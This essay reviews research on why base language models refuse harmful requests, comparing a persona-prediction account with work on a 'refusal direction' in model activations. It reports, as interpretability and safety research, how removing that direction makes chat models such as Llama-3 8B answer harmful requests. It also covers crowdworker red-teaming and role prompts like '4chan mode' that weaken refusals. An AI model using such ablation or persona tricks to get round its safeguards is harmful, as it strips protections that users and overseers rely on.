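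If a model trained only on web text refused as often as one also trained on instruction data, instruction data would not be the cause, but ChatGPT replies copied onto the web still could be. To test both explanations, researchers would need to train four models from scratch, using web text from before or after ChatGPT's release, each with and without instruction data. The model with older text and no instruction data would probably still refuse some harmful requests, since LLaMA 1 and Pythia 12B, whose training data was similar, both did. Its refusal rate would estimate how much refusal other explanations must account for.

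## The view that the model predicts how an assistant would answer

Some readers of *Base LLMs refuse too* were not surprised by its results. One commented that assistants quite often refuse instructions, especially harmful ones, so a model that predicts an assistant's reply will refuse them too. Another agreed, and expected a base model to predict far fewer scruples from a "henchman" than from an "assistant". On this view, the prompt template establishes what kind of speaker is replying, and the model predicts what such a speaker would probably say.

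This view can explain refusals by models whose training text is older than ChatGPT. Newer models may have learned the assistant character from chatbot transcripts, but older text already contained secretaries, pharmacists, bank clerks and the talking computers of science fiction.

### Refusing in character

The web-phrasing explanation depends on how often people write a particular refusal. This view instead attributes the refusal to what the text implies about the speaker, so the model could refuse even if that exact wording were rare. Similarly, someone reading a detective novel can guess that the family doctor won't help poison a patient without ever having read a doctor's reply to such a request.

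*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a base model to an author who has to work out the characters' psychology. In its example, the base version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes a story in which a woman asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. He lets her down because of his ambition, which a count of stock phrases would not predict.

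The view has a simple mathematical form. A base model cannot know who is speaking, so its probability of a refusal is an average over the possible speakers:

P(refusal) = sum over speakers of P(speaker, given the text) × P(refusal, given the speaker and the request).

Suppose there are only two kinds of speaker. Conscientious professionals decline 90% of harmful requests, everyone else declines 5%, and both decline 2% of harmless ones. The text before the reply changes only the chance that the speaker is a professional:

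| Text before the reply | Chance of a professional | Harmful requests declined | Harmless requests declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Henchman:" | 5% | 9% | 2% |
| "Assistant:" | 50% | 48% | 2% |
| "Assistant:" after a description of a professional | 95% | 86% | 2% |

These invented numbers show how the view could explain selective refusals. The view adds to the claim that people on the web refuse selectively by making the refusal rate depend on the speaker as well as the request.

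The commenters gave no evidence that assistants often refuse. Most assistants in novels and office correspondence probably do as their employers ask. For the view to hold, assistants only have to decline harmful requests, which is more plausible, but nobody seems to have counted those refusals either.

### Pythia 12B and the helpful assistant

The best evidence for the view comes from a small check in the same discussion. A reader suspected that the base models had received some safety training before release, and suggested testing Pythia because its training text is known. One of the post's authors replied with results for Pythia 12B, which was trained on the Pile.

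With only the labels "User:" and "Assistant:" around each request, Pythia refused 13% of harmful requests. It refused 100% when the prompt began with the introduction that Vicuna uses, which describes a chat between a curious user and an artificial intelligence assistant that "gives helpful, detailed, and polite answers to the user's questions." Many of these were incompetent refusals like those of LLaMA 1 7B.

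Neither sentence of the introduction is about harm or refusing. Pythia can't have learned to associate this introduction with Vicuna's refusals, because its training data, the Pile, is older than Vicuna. That makes the result hard to explain by how often a phrase appears overall, which was the same with and without the introduction.

It is still odd that describing the speaker as helpful raises the refusal rate. The words "helpful" and "polite" may suggest a respectable professional, who wouldn't explain how to build a bomb. But such a person would object to the bomb, whereas many of Pythia's replies gave inability as the reason.

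The words "artificial intelligence" may explain the pleas better, because they could have led Pythia to imitate a voice assistant such as Siri or Alexa, with its apologetic error messages. Marks and colleagues mention other researchers' related finding that components representing chatbots such as Alexa are often active in a model during conversations between a user and an assistant. If Pythia was imitating such a limited assistant, it should also have refused many harmless requests.

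The introduction may also have made the replies more coherent without much changing the character the model predicted. According to the write-up of the check, Pythia was "pretty dumb" and often produced nonsense. Suppose that with the plain template only 15% of its replies made sense, and that 87% of those were refusals. The refusal rate would be 0.15 × 0.87, or 13%. An introduction that kept the model to the dialogue could then raise the rate to nearly 90%, even if the character was no more inclined to refuse than before.

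The check has other weaknesses. The comment doesn't include the number of requests or the refusal rate on harmless ones. The labels also changed, from "User:" and "Assistant:" to "USER:" and "ASSISTANT:". If the author used the phrase list from the post, the refusal count could also be too high, because that list includes "As an AI". A model whose prompt describes an artificial intelligence assistant is more likely to open a reply that way, even if it goes on to answer.

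The most important missing figure is the refusal rate on harmless requests. In the invented table, a better description of the assistant raises refusals of harmful requests without changing refusals of harmless ones. A model that answered every request with the same apology would also refuse 100% of harmful requests. Pythia's result therefore suggests that text about the speaker can affect refusals, but it can't show that the predicted speaker refused because the requests were harmful.

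A description isn't necessary for a base model to refuse, since LLaMA 1 7B refused about half of the harmful requests without this introduction.

### Assistants made from base models before ChatGPT

Anthropic had already used a prompt to make base models act as assistants. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues placed 14 fictional conversations, about 4,600 words in all, before a user's request. The assistant in these conversations is always polite, helpful and accurate, but none of them shows it refusing a dangerous request. The models still often avoided harmful behaviour, which Askell and colleagues attribute to the "personality" that the prompt gave the AI.

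This is close to what the assistant-prediction view claims. The models had up to 52 billion weights and learned mostly from filtered Common Crawl text and internet books. The paper appeared almost a year before ChatGPT, so the models could not have learned this behavior from copied ChatGPT refusals.

To measure the effect, Askell and colleagues wrote about 50 comparisons on harm. Each one set a better reply against a worse one, and the model's choice was the reply with the higher value of

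log [P(reply, given the question) ÷ P(reply)].

The division matters for the dispute about common phrases because it means an apology gains nothing from being common. If an apology has a probability of 0.001 in general and 0.002 after a particular question, only the doubling counts. The prompt of 14 conversations improved the models' choices on harm, and larger models given this prompt tended to choose better. However, choosing between two prepared replies is easier than writing a refusal, and Askell and colleagues do not give a refusal rate.

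The benefit largely vanished when people tried to defeat it. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, recruited 324 crowdworkers to make Anthropic's models produce offensive or harmful replies. The "plain" models had one example conversation before the request, and the "prompted" models had the 14 conversations. The attackers reported about the same success against both. Harm scores from a separate model also differed little, and at 52 billion weights the plain model scored as slightly less harmful.

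This counts against the idea that a fuller picture of a good assistant reliably produces more refusals. It doesn't test the effect of the assistant character, because the single example also presented an assistant. The procedure could also hide a moderate tendency to refuse, because the attacker saw two replies at each turn and picked the more harmful one. If a model refused half the time, independently for each reply, both replies would be refusals only a quarter of the time. Ganguli and colleagues report how often attacks succeeded but give no refusal rates, and they suggest that their attackers were more adversarial than the fixed texts in the earlier tests.

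Another of their results suggests that the prompted models could at least evade a request. In one version of the experiment, a program drew 16 replies from a prompted model and showed the attacker only the two that a scoring model rated least harmful. This version was the hardest to attack, and Ganguli and colleagues observed that its replies tended to be harmless by being evasive. Because the program only selected replies, the prompted model must already have been producing evasive ones, though not necessarily as its usual answer. If one reply in five were evasive, a set of 16 would contain at least two evasive replies about 86% of the time.

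The prompted models may not have been pure base models, though. Ganguli and colleagues also trained versions to imitate the effect of the 14 conversations without including them in the prompt, which changed the models' weights.

### Anthropic's persona selection model

Marks and colleagues give the fullest current statement of the view, though they don't claim it is original. They propose that a model learns during pretraining to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems, and that chat training then refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. A template can already elicit a rudimentary assistant from a base model.

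Some of the evidence that Marks and colleagues cite comes from base models. Lu and colleagues found an "Assistant Axis", a direction in a model's activations that seems to track how much the current speaker resembles an AI assistant. Helpful, professional characters lie near the assistant's end. The same axis exists in the base versions of the models, where it appears to represent people who resemble assistants. A base model given the label "Assistant:" therefore seems to have suitable characters to draw on. Marks and colleagues do not report whether shifting a base model's activations along this axis changes how often it refuses.

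They also describe a coin toss in which the user announces the result but the assistant would carry out the harmful task. In one version, a user proposes that the assistant work out dice odds if the coin lands heads and write a program for poisoning a city's water supply if it lands tails. The text stops just before the user announces the result. The chat model Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 such prompts, its base model typically gave each result a probability of about 50%.

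The coin is fair and this user has no scruples, so a base model that simply predicts the scene should give even odds. The result fits the assistant-prediction view, because the base model did not steer the text away from harm when someone other than the assistant was speaking. But a base model with no tendency to refuse in any role would also give even odds. The same base model's refusal rate would help distinguish these two explanations, but Marks and colleagues do not report it.

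In its summary of this work, Anthropic is confident that persona selection is an important part of how current AI assistants behave, but less sure how complete the account is. This confidence is about chat models. Marks and colleagues note that the few internal features found only after chat training often relate to refusal, so a character learned in pretraining may not fully explain a chat model's refusals.

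### What the view rules out

One objection is that the view fits any result. A refusal can be explained as the base model predicting a scrupulous assistant, compliance as predicting an obliging one, and a claim not to understand as predicting a dim one. A version of this objection applies to Marks and colleagues. They explain some bizarre mistakes by chat models as failures of the underlying network to portray the Assistant well, just as a novelist who believes that water boils at 50°C may have a character say so. This explanation is reasonable in each case, but with a model as weak as Pythia it could account for almost any result that contradicts the view.

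This view can be tested if its supporters commit to predictions in advance. If it is right, a model's refusal rate for the same request should change with the speaker the prompt describes. The model should refuse less often as a henchman than as a bank clerk, and if it refuses equally often as either, the view is wrong about that model. To avoid explaining results after the fact, researchers could first ask people how likely each character would be to refuse each request, then check whether the model's refusals follow those ratings.

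A better version would put two speakers in the same prompt. It might describe Tobias as a careful bank clerk and Maren as a smuggler's henchman, give the request, and end with one of their names, so that only the final name differed between prompts. Researchers would then swap the descriptions to cancel out any effect of the names. If the clerk refused more often than the henchman with either name, neither the frequency of a refusal phrase nor a learned link between refusals and the word "Assistant" could explain the difference.

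Some evidence suggests that models can use a description in this way. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model used German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. Changing the character a model plays can also weaken its refusals. In informal tests, Ganguli and colleagues asked a chat model to play a malevolent character, for instance by entering "4chan mode", and it gave harmful and offensive replies. Neither result shows how often a base model refuses.

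Some results already described fit the view less well. Llama-3.1-8B refused no more often when Chawla and colleagues gave it a safety instruction, although such an instruction should suggest a more careful speaker. Putting a full stop and two line breaks before "Okay" made the Olmo 3 base model's refusals far more selective, but punctuation doesn't change an assistant's principles. A defender of the view could reply that the punctuation indicated which kind of document the model was continuing. That may be true, but then the type of document explains the change, and the assistant's character adds little to the explanation.

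The view also implies that a base model shouldn't refuse when the text has no user or assistant. Marks and colleagues gave the chat model Claude Sonnet 4.5 such a text, an unfinished list of steps for making anthrax, and it always changed the subject. They take this as evidence against treating chat models as pure predictors. If a base model did the same, that would be evidence against this view of base models, since the most likely continuation of a list is another step.

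No one appears to have published a test of contrasting speakers on a base model trained before ChatGPT. The Pythia check comes closest, but it compared a bare label with a fuller description of the same kind of speaker. Similarly, the Anthropic experiments compared one example conversation with 14. Pythia would also be a poor choice for the henchman test because it refuses only 13% of harmful requests as an assistant, so its refusal rate could not fall much. LLaMA 1 7B would be a better choice because it refuses about half. If that rate fell to 30% on the same 100 requests when the speaker was a henchman, the drop would be too large to attribute to chance.

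## The view that pretraining builds a refusal mechanism that chat training strengthens

Changing the speaker in a prompt can show what a base model predicts, but not which part of the network produces the prediction. The mechanism view holds that a base model's network already contains a link from harm to refusal, and that its chat version still relies on that link. There is fairly good evidence that base models contain the link, but the evidence that chat models still use it is mixed and varies from model to model.

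### The refusal direction

A language model processes each token through a series of layers, and at every layer the token has a list of several thousand numbers, its activations. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the part of those numbers that controls refusal in 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and calculated

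**r** = (mean activations on harmful requests) − (mean activations on harmless requests).

Both means come from the same layer and the same token, which is part of the template text between the request and the model's reply. The result, **r**, is the refusal direction because it points from the average harmless request towards the average harmful one.

Suppose each token had only two activations, with averages of (3, 4) for harmful requests and (1, 4) for harmless ones. The refusal direction would be the difference between them, (2, 0). Its second number is 0 because the second activation has the same average for both kinds of request.

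The subtraction captures every difference between the two sets, not just harmfulness. If the harmful requests are also longer or harder, **r** will partly reflect length or difficulty. The subtraction also can't show whether the model uses the difference, so researchers need to test whether the direction causes refusals.

### Adding and removing the direction

If the direction causes refusals, adding it to a model's activations should make the model refuse harmless requests. In the invented example, a harmless request's activations would change from (1, 5) to (3, 5), so the first number would match that of a typical harmful request and the second would stay the same. When Arditi and colleagues added the direction to Gemma 7B IT's activations and asked for three benefits of yoga, the model declined on the grounds that the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

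Removing the direction tests whether refusal depends on it. The researchers set the part of the activations along **r** to zero, so (3, 5) would become (0, 5). In Llama-3 8B Instruct, this cut refusals from 95% to 1%. The share of replies that a separate classifier labeled safe fell from 97% to 15%, so the model was mostly complying rather than writing nonsense. Across the 13 models, scores on most general tests barely changed, so removal is unlikely to have simply broken them.

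Arditi and colleagues checked whether removal worked by preventing the model from writing its usual apology. They asked the altered Llama model to say "I cannot provide instructions on how to make a bomb", the sentence that the unaltered model used to refuse such a request, and it did. This is one example from one model, but it suggests that the decision to refuse is separate from the wording of the refusal. The frequency of that wording on the web is relevant only to how a model phrases a refusal.

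Results from the same paper and from later work suggest that the idea of a single direction is too simple. With Llama 2's default system prompt, which includes instructions to be safe, removing the direction from the 7B chat model produced harmful replies to only 22.6% of 159 HarmBench requests, compared with 79.9% without the prompt. For the 70B model, the figures were 4.4% and 62.9%. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi tested four models that write out their reasoning before answering. Removing the direction increased harmful compliance less reliably than in ordinary chat models, and it noticeably damaged other abilities.

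Joad and colleagues could raise refusals by adding almost any of their directions, so a direction that causes refusals when added may not be part of how the model normally refuses.

The result of a removal test can also depend on the method. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, removed the direction from the chat version of Olmo 3 in two ways. One reduced refusals from 57.5% to zero. The other, which acted on the output of a single layer, changed whether the model refused for half of 100 harmful requests, mostly by adding refusals, so the refusal rate rose from 62% to 78%. A failed removal is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a different method might have worked.

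### The case for a mechanism that predates chat training

Arditi and colleagues wrote that base models "do not refuse harmful requests". To find out whether chat training creates the refusal direction or uses something already learned in pretraining, they took the direction from each of four chat models and compared it with the activations of the corresponding base model.

The base models' activations had high cosine similarity with the chat direction on harmful requests and low similarity on harmless ones, much as in the chat models. The researchers concluded that the representation already exists in the base model and that safety training repurposes it for refusal.

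For this comparison, the researchers gave the base models only the request and a line break, with no "User:" or "Assistant:" labels to prompt an assistant's reply. The base models therefore distinguished harmful from harmless requests in a way that doesn't depend on predicting an assistant. But for the same reason, the result is weak evidence about refusal. The direction may represent harm, or the subject matter of harmful requests, without affecting whether a base model declines. The researchers did not test this by adding the direction to a base model or removing it from one.

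Kissane and colleagues did both, using directions from base models and from their chat versions. Adding either kind to the base models raised their refusal rate on harmful requests to more than 88%, close to the chat models' average of 90%. The base models also began to refuse harmless Alpaca requests. The replies produced with the base and chat directions usually differed only slightly in wording.

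The researchers could adjust the number by which they multiplied the direction, so the 88% refusal rate shows only that the direction can make a base model refuse when it is strong enough. It doesn't show that the direction is normally that strong, or that chat training works by strengthening it.

Adding the chat direction could also make the base model refuse even if the two models share no mechanism for refusing. If the direction merely raises the probability of "I" or "Sorry" as the first word, the base model will complete the refusal, since Qi and colleagues showed that base models readily continue a refusal already begun.

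Removing the refusal direction gives better evidence. When Kissane and colleagues removed it from the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, the models almost entirely stopped refusing, so their refusals depended on it. Removing it from LLaMA 1 7B had no such effect. The researchers took the Qwen and Gemma results as evidence that the base and chat versions use the same mechanism, and that chat training reinforces it.

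This is the strongest result in favour of the view, and it rules out the simplest rival, that the model apologises regardless of the request. Such a model would keep apologising after the difference between its harmful and harmless activations was removed, unless the removal also disturbed whatever produced the apology.

The experiment shows that the base model depends on the direction, but the claim of a shared mechanism also requires that the chat model still depends on what the base model used. To check this, researchers have to take the base model's direction and test it in the chat model.

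### Testing the base model's direction in chat models

Du and colleagues ran this test on four chat-trained models, including the chat versions of Qwen and Gemma from the 2024 experiment. They removed a direction to see whether refusals of harmful requests stopped, and added it to see whether the model began to refuse harmless ones. Each test used 100 requests. The table compares the effects of the chat-trained model's own direction with those of the base model's direction:

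| Chat-trained model | Harmful requests refused, unaltered | Own direction removed | Base direction removed | Harmless requests refused, own direction added | Base direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 98% | 1% | 95% | 100% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT | 99% | 79% | 99% | 100% | 85% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | 85% | 4% | 13% | 68% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 9B IT | 98% | 0% | 87% | 75% | 9% |

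The result is clearest in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where removing the model's own direction almost ended its refusals but removing the base model's direction barely changed them. The two directions also had a very low cosine similarity. If chat training had only strengthened the difference the base model already had, removing the base direction should have reduced refusals about as much as removing the chat one.

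The same researchers compared directions for truth, which they calculated by subtracting a model's average activations on false statements from those on true ones. The base and chat versions had very similar truth directions, and the base direction could change the chat model's judgement of a statement about as well as the chat model's own direction. So directions can remain usable after chat training, and the failure with refusal does not mean the method fails in general.

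Du and colleagues conclude that chat training changes the refusal direction and that the base direction has limited use in chat models. Their figures for Qwen don't fit that conclusion well. Removing the base direction cut the chat model's refusals from 85% to 13%, not far from the 4% left after removing the chat model's own direction. The view that chat training strengthens an existing mechanism holds up reasonably well for Qwen, although adding the base direction worked less well. The view fails for Gemma, because removing the base direction stopped the base model from refusing, but the chat model still refused 87% of harmful requests. Chat training must have given Gemma another way to refuse or changed the old one considerably.

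Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT is a partial exception. It is Llama-3.1-8B after training only on example answers, without the later stages that reward better replies. Adding the base direction made it refuse 85% of harmless requests, compared with 59% for the base model. Du and colleagues suggest that this model is unusually prone to refuse, and that a later training stage in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct may have reduced the tendency.

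That comparison is unreliable because one model is not an earlier stage of the other. The Tulu model was trained on the Allen Institute's data, while Meta trained the Instruct model separately from the same base. The two could differ because of the example answers they were trained on as much as because of any later training stage.

Removing the Tulu model's direction from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reduced refusals from 98% to 36%, and adding it made the model refuse 98% of harmless requests. Two developers trained these models from the same base model on different data, yet the models' directions were much more interchangeable with each other than either was with the base model's. Perhaps the two models learned similar refusals from their different data. Or both developers may have strengthened a signal that was already in the base model but that subtracting harmless from harmful activations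 failed to isolate. In that case, the mechanism view would be partly right about Llama too.

### Why the base direction may be a poor test

A mismatch between the base direction and the chat direction weakens removal more than addition. Let *c* be the cosine similarity between the two directions. Adding the base direction pushes the model along the chat direction by a share *c* of the added length. Removing the base direction takes away only a share *c*² of the activations' component along the chat direction. With a similarity of 0.5, addition would provide half of the push, but removal would take away only a quarter of the signal.

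If adding a direction supplies only half of the intended change, a larger multiplier can make up the rest, but no similar adjustment exists for removing a direction. This may be why adding the base model's direction could make the Tulu model refuse harmless requests, while removing it didn't stop the model from refusing harmful ones. A failed removal therefore doesn't prove that two directions are unrelated.

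For Llama-3.1-8B, some of the low similarity could also reflect which token each direction came from. Du and colleagues tried every token and layer and kept the most effective combination. The chosen token was the last one before the reply for the chat model and the fourth from the end for the base model. The base model's token is probably at or near the end of the request, since the template finishes with "Assistant:", so activations there may have more to do with the request than with the coming reply. The choice of token can't explain the result for Gemma, whose two directions came from the same layer and token.

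The base model of Llama-3.1-8B also kept refusing after its own refusal direction was removed. Its refusal rate fell from 21% to 17%, a drop small enough to be chance, although adding the direction raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 59%. LLaMA 1 7B behaved the same way, but the age of its training text is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Llama-3.1-8B is from 2024.

These models may still have a refusal mechanism that doesn't lie along one direction. Yu and colleagues eliminated nearly all refusals in three base models, including Llama-3-8B, by switching off small sets of neurons.

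The name "refusal direction" may also be misleading when the direction comes from a base model. In a chat model that refuses 98% of harmful requests and no harmless ones, the difference between harmful and harmless requests is almost the same as the difference between refused and answered ones. But the base version of Llama-3.1-8B did not refuse 79% of the harmful requests, so subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives a direction that mostly describes harmful requests the model did not refuse. A better comparison would subtract the average for harmful requests the base model answered from the average for those it refused.

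### Olmo 3 before and after chat training

Olmo 3's developers released copies of the model from many points in training, so researchers can study when the refusal direction forms. Reblitz-Richardson compared the refusal direction in the finished base model with the one in the chat version and found a cosine similarity of 0.155. Random directions with the same pattern of variation as the model's activations exceed 0.070 only 5% of the time. The base model's direction is therefore related to the chat model's, but only weakly.

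Reblitz-Richardson split the 400 harmful and 400 harmless requests in half and calculated each direction once from each half. The two versions agreed almost perfectly, so measurement noise doesn't explain the low figure.

The similarity also didn't grow during the last stage of pretraining. Across 13 copies of the model from that stage, it stayed between 0.139 and 0.155 while the base direction settled into its final form. If pretraining were gradually building the mechanism that the chat model uses, one might expect the similarity to rise. But Olmo 3 had already seen instruction data during midtraining, which comes before the last stage, so the 13 copies can't show whether the similarity rose then or much earlier.

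Representations of moral content developed differently. Reblitz-Richardson measured them by comparing activations on morally loaded text, such as a driver stopping to help a fallen cyclist, with activations on neutral text. The representations' similarity to their final version was already 0.869 after 1,000 steps of pretraining and was 0.999 by the end of pretraining.

The paper compares this 0.999 with the 0.155 for refusal, which exaggerates the contrast because the first figure compares two points in pretraining, while the second compares the base model with the chat model. For moral content, the similarity between the base model and the version trained on example answers was 0.757, and it barely changed in later stages. The fair comparison is between 0.757 and 0.155, which is still a large gap. Chat training altered the moral representations somewhat but left them recognisable, unlike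 the refusal direction.

Reblitz-Richardson describes a refusal direction in the main text as the difference between requests that a model refuses and those it complies with, but took the base direction from harmful and harmless requests, according to the appendix, so it doesn't represent the base model's own refusals. Reblitz-Richardson also took it from a control token in the chat template, just before the assistant's reply. The instruction data in Olmo 3's midtraining separated messages with line breaks instead, so the base model may not have treated that token as the start of an answer. A template that suits the base model could produce a higher similarity.

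The study is a preprint by a single author, who used Anthropic's Claude extensively for experimental scripts and drafting. But Reblitz-Richardson published the main decision rules before running the tests and released the data. The result also agrees with what Du and colleagues found using different code and a different model, Llama-3.1-8B. It would be more persuasive if another team repeated the study with a direction taken from requests that the base model refused.

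### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

The conflicting results would make sense if pretraining teaches a model to recognise harm and chat training builds most of the link between recognising harm and refusing. Base and chat models would then respond similarly to harmful requests, as Arditi and colleagues found, but differ in the signal that directly controls refusal, as the Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo 3 models do.

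These findings are mathematically compatible. Suppose that in a base model, harmful requests score 1 unit higher than harmless ones along the chat model's direction, but also differ from them by 6.4 units in other respects, such as subject and vocabulary. The cosine similarity between the base direction and the chat direction would be 1 ÷ √(1² + 6.4²), or about 0.15. If scores along the chat direction vary little within each kind of request, that direction will still reliably separate the two kinds in the base model. A direction can therefore be present in a base model yet account for only a small part of how the model distinguishes harmful requests.

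The explanation holds only if recognizing harm is separate from refusing inside a model. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested this in the chat models Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the template. The models' mistakes were the informative cases, because harmfulness and refusal don't coincide when a model answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one.

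At the end of the request, the models' internal representations of harmful requests they answered resembled those of other harmful requests. By the end of the template, they resembled those of harmless requests that the models answered. Harmless requests that the models refused showed the opposite pattern. The models therefore seem to represent harm first and form the decision to refuse over the few template tokens that follow. When Zhao and colleagues left out those tokens, refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2.

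They also tested whether the two directions have different effects. After a harmless request, such as how to "kill the lights", they asked the model whether the request could cause harm. It normally answers no. Adding the direction for harm made it more likely to answer yes, while adding the direction for refusal did not change the answer. If both directions represented the same thing, they should have changed the answer in the same way.

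Reblitz-Richardson repeated a version of this test with mixed results. Adding the harm direction reversed 33% of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's judgements. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it reversed 23% in the first test but none in a more careful one that matched the size of the change and included random directions for comparison.

When Zhao and colleagues trained chat models to accept harmful requests, the models' internal representation of harm hardly changed. Further training can therefore break the link between recognizing harm and refusing, while leaving recognition intact. This makes it more plausible that chat training can create that link without teaching models to recognize harm.

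In a further experiment on the chat version of Olmo 3, Reblitz-Richardson tested what the decision to refuse depends on by swapping parts of the activations between pairs of similar requests. In one pair, the requests were for help embezzling an employer's funds and for help managing them honestly. Swapping only the direction for harm reproduced 33% of the full effect on the refusal signal. Swapping 16 directions for moral content reproduced 24% of that effect, but 66% of the effect on the model's moral judgements.

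Refusal in Olmo 3 seems to depend on a narrow signal for harm and little on the wider moral content formed in pretraining. With only 42 pairs, the gap between refusal and moral judgement could be due to chance. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also behaved differently, with figures of 85% for refusal and 79% for moral judgement. Chat training may draw on different pretrained material in different models.

All of this fits a division of labour between pretraining and chat training, as does Marks and colleagues' observation that the few features found only after chat training often relate to refusal. The division can't be strict, though. Base models refuse harmful requests far more often than harmless ones, so pretraining must have connected recognition of harm to refusal to some extent. Adding the base direction to the base version of Llama-3.1-8B made it refuse harmless requests, which shows that a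 working connection existed before chat training. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the chat model still depended heavily on the base direction. The claim that chat training builds most of the link therefore seems about right for Llama-3.1-8B, plausible for Olmo 3 and Gemma 2 9B, and too strong for Qwen.

The studies that separate harm from refusal used chat models, so they don't show whether base models also separate the two. Zhao and colleagues propose following the representation of harm through training, and base models would suit their method well. They had to look for a chat model's mistakes, whereas a base model answers many harmful requests and refuses many others. If the activations just before a base model's reply grouped requests by whether it was about to refuse, the model would have a separate signal for refusing. If they grouped requests only by harm, its refusals would have to come from something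 less distinct.

### What a shared direction can say about training text

Even if a direction worked equally well in a base model and its chat version, this would not refute the web-phrasing explanation, because it is about the training text rather than the trained network.

Suppose two models learn from different collections of text. In the first collection, pharmacists, lawyers and forum members decline harmful requests in their own words. The second contains the same requests, but each is followed by "Sorry, I can't help with that", copied from a chatbot. Either model predicts the next word better if it detects harm and raises the probability of declining. Training could therefore build a similar direction in both models, and removing it could stop both from refusing. The experiments on directions would not show which model had learned from copied phrases.

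The same ambiguity affects chatbot text and curated data. Qwen's developers probably used instruction data in pretraining. If that data contained refusals, the direction shared by the two versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B would be real, but it would be misleading to say that ordinary web text had built it before chat training began.

To find out where such a direction comes from, researchers would have to vary the training text. They could train one model on older web text and another on the same text with chatbot refusals added, give both the same chat training, and then test whether each base model's direction also works in its chat version. If it worked only in the model trained on chatbot refusals, those refusals would be the likely source of the shared mechanism. If it worked equally well in both, older web text would be enough to produce the mechanism.
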